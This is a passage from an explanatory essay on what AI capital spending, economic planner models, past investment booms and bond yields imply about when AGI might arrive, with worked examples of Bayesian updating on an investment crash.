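Wachter and Wachter try to infer managers' beliefs from their budgets. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, they owned about $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested about $2.45 trillion, if the estimates for the last two years are right. After replacing old equipment, this is enough to raise the total they own to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times the original amount. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own rises in proportion to productivity, so the managers are acting as if AI had made their sector 2.7 times as productive.

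In Wachter and Wachter's model, spending through 2027 implies one jump in productivity, which is far more than sceptical economists expect but much less than AGI. The sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom. If no further jump follows, the model adds about 5 percentage points to US economic growth between now and 2030. In their "singularity" scenario, two more jumps of the same size raise that addition to 58 points. The spending doesn't imply those further jumps, and they give each one a 50% chance because that is the most uncertain value possible.

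They also warn that their method reveals managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, or the market shares they expect could add up to more than the whole market. Cautious managers, though, may be investing less than their beliefs justify.

Some of the money may still be a bet on AGI, but even a large bet doesn't require much confidence. Suppose AGI would be worth $30 trillion to its owners and a chance of getting it cost $725 billion in total. The bet would break even at a probability of 725/30,000, or about 2.4%. The $30 trillion is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much AGI would be worth or how much of that its developers could keep.

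| Example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| One year's spending, for a prize worth $30 trillion today | 2.4% |
| The same, but ordinary customers pay back half of the money | 1.2% |
| The prize arrives in ten years, and investors want 15% a year | 9.8% |
| Five years of the same spending, ignoring delay | 12% |

A company's budget reflects the probability of AGI multiplied by the payoff, so neither can be inferred from the budget alone. A 5% chance of $30 trillion gives a company the same reason to invest as a 50% chance of $3 trillion. At most, the spending shows that the companies don't consider AGI almost impossible, and it doesn't show even that if revenue from ordinary customers will repay the whole investment.

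Epoch AI's GATE, a model of the world economy, is a more serious version of this calculation. In the model, compute makes AI able to do more tasks, AI then raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. *GATE* (2025) reports that the planner may put more than 10% of world output into compute, about 50 times actual spending at the time. The planner invests years before most of the benefits arrive because automating work sooner is so valuable.

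Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the planner's ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what the world's workers earn in a year. They then assumed that the planner sees a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, and that developers capture only part of the value of their research. These changes lowered the ideal investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even a planner who sees a 50% chance that full automation is impossible would therefore invest far more than companies do now.

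The four companies invested $410 billion in 2025, about a sixtieth of the planner's $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could also be evidence that investors consider full automation unlikely, or that they expect governments and competitors to take most of the gains. On that view, AI spending is lower than one would expect if AGI were near.

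Neither conclusion is safe. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute, which is a large part of what the forecaster wants to know. It also leaves out the robots that physical work would need. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump in investment in the model unrealistic and advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub adds that the model has no detailed account of how people and AI complement each other. GATE does show that enormous investment can be reasonable despite serious doubt about whether full automation is possible.

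### Earlier investment booms

People have made very large bets on new technology before. The figures in this table are approximate.

| Boom | Sum spent | Promise | Result for investors | Result for the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | £250 million by 1850, over 40% of a year's GDP | Lines between most towns, and high dividends | Shares lost about two-thirds of their value from 1845 to 1850 | The network tripled to over 6,000 miles |
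| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | $500 billion | Internet traffic that would double every 100 days | WorldCom, Global Crossing and many others went bankrupt | Traffic doubled about once a year, and later services used the spare fibre |
| Self-driving cars, to 2022 | $100 billion | Driverless cars in wide use by about 2021 | Uber sold its project, and Ford and Volkswagen closed theirs | Driverless taxis in some cities, but no car that can drive itself everywhere |

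As a share of GDP, AI spending falls between the telecoms and railway booms. Wachter and Wachter put the telecoms peak at about 1.5% of US GDP and the five companies' 2026 investment at 2.4%. British railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847.

Railway and telecoms investors lost money on technologies that worked. They misjudged how many lines people would use and how much people would pay for them. The telecoms companies also shared a false belief about how fast traffic was growing, so the fact that many were building at once was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

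Self-driving cars are a better comparison for AGI, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. The companies developing them employed many of the best engineers in the field and saw test results that the public did not, but they still expected success years too early. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that well-informed companies will spend $100 billion on a goal more than a decade away. This is a reason to assign a higher probability to heavy spending if AGI is far away when calculating the Bayes factor.

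Investors could also lose money if five companies built AGI at about the same time and competed on price, because customers might then get nearly all the benefit. Conversely, companies could earn back every dollar through advertising, cloud services and programming tools without ever building AGI. Investors' profits and losses are therefore evidence about business conditions first, and about AGI only if the forecaster knows what caused them.

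An AI bust would leave less behind than the earlier busts did. Unused fibre could stay in the ground for years until someone needed it. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, 32% of that value is left after four years and 6% after ten, although the buildings and power connections last longer.

### What interest rates imply

Investors' beliefs might be informative, as well as those of company managers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected transformative AI soon, *real* interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and no reason if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

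In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, then 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year, which would give a rate above 31%.

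Investors who think such growth is merely possible would push rates up by less. As an extreme case, suppose that an extra dollar will be worth nothing if transformative AI arrives, because people will be either dead or extremely rich. A 20% chance of this before a bond matures then lowers the bond's price by 20%. That adds about 2.2 percentage points to the yearly yield of a ten-year bond, but only about 0.7 to that of a 30-year bond.

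In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a similar argument in an appendix to support their forecast that AGI by 2043 is unlikely.

It is hard to infer a probability from today's interest rates because nobody knows what they would be without AI. On the extreme assumption above, the 2.7% yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds implies a 6% chance of transformative AI within 30 years if the yield without AI would be 2.5%, a 19% chance if it would be 2%, and a 39% chance if it would be 1%. Government borrowing and central bank policy could easily move yields by that much.

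There are also good reasons to doubt that AI would raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth consists largely of new kinds of products, an extra dollar may still be worth a lot in a rich future, so people will keep saving for that future.

Interest rates also depend on who gains from AGI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his main example, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares, while buyers of safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Wachter and Wachter expect growth to average about 7% a year in the long run, but in their model uncertainty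 about growth increases demand for safe assets, so the interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

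To check whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, a result as extreme as the real one came up about 4% of the time using a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30. They then split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The result was stronger for the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, with corresponding figures of 0.7% and 4%. The other 13 had no clear effect.

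The fall in yields is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts, since good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, the theory implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi find such large changes surprising and consider other explanations. Wealthy investors may have put their gains from AI into safe bonds, or AI may have made ordinary savers more anxious about their incomes.

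Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields are bad news for AI. Their explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price, in US share prices overall or in Nvidia's share price. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that developers kept private, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download and run.

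These results are some evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy. They don't show when investors expect AGI, or even whether higher rates would mean that they expect it sooner. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that expecting AGI raises rates and a 40% chance that it lowers them. If investors expect AGI, and the chance of high rates is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, the overall chance of high rates is 56%. If the chance is 50% when investors don't expect AGI, the Bayes factor is only 1.12. High rates would then be only weak evidence that investors expect AGI, and investors could be wrong.

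### How to update on a crash

A crash in AI investment would reduce future compute. Whether the forecaster should also conclude that AGI is harder than she thought depends on why investors withdrew.

| Cause of the crash | What to conclude about the difficulty of AGI |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates, or a war | Nothing |
| A price war between developers, while people use AI more than ever | Very little |
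| Customers leave because AI cannot do long, poorly defined work | It is probably harder |
| Governments restrict AI after alarming results | It may be easier |

A forecaster often won't know at first what caused a crash in spending. Suppose she puts the probability that AGI is near at 20%, and thinks a crash within three years has a 20% chance if AGI is near and a 35% chance if it is far. A crash would then lower her forecast to 12.5%, before any adjustment for lost compute, and three years without one should raise it to 23.5%. If she counts a crash as evidence that AGI is far, she should also count a continuing boom as evidence that it is near. She can't consistently update on a crash if she ignored the boom because it seemed to reveal nothing about difficulty.

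Double counting can happen here too. If investors leave because new models disappoint, the disappointing tests and the crash are largely the same evidence. After lowering her forecast to account for the tests, she might give a crash a 25% chance if AGI is near and a 28% chance if it is far. If her forecast was 20% after the tests, the crash would lower it only to about 18%.

A fall in how much people use AI is stronger evidence than a fall in investment, which is stronger evidence than a fall in share prices. Share prices were a very poor guide to the internet's future in the early 2000s. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost over three-quarters of its value, while internet traffic kept doubling about once a year.

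A crash also doesn't undo what AI has already achieved. A model that could complete a two-day programming task before the crash can still do it afterwards, so the forecaster has no reason to discard her estimate of how much progress is left. She should check whether test scores and customers' use of AI began to slow before investment did. If they were still rising when investment fell, the crash is probably better evidence about finance than about how near AGI is.
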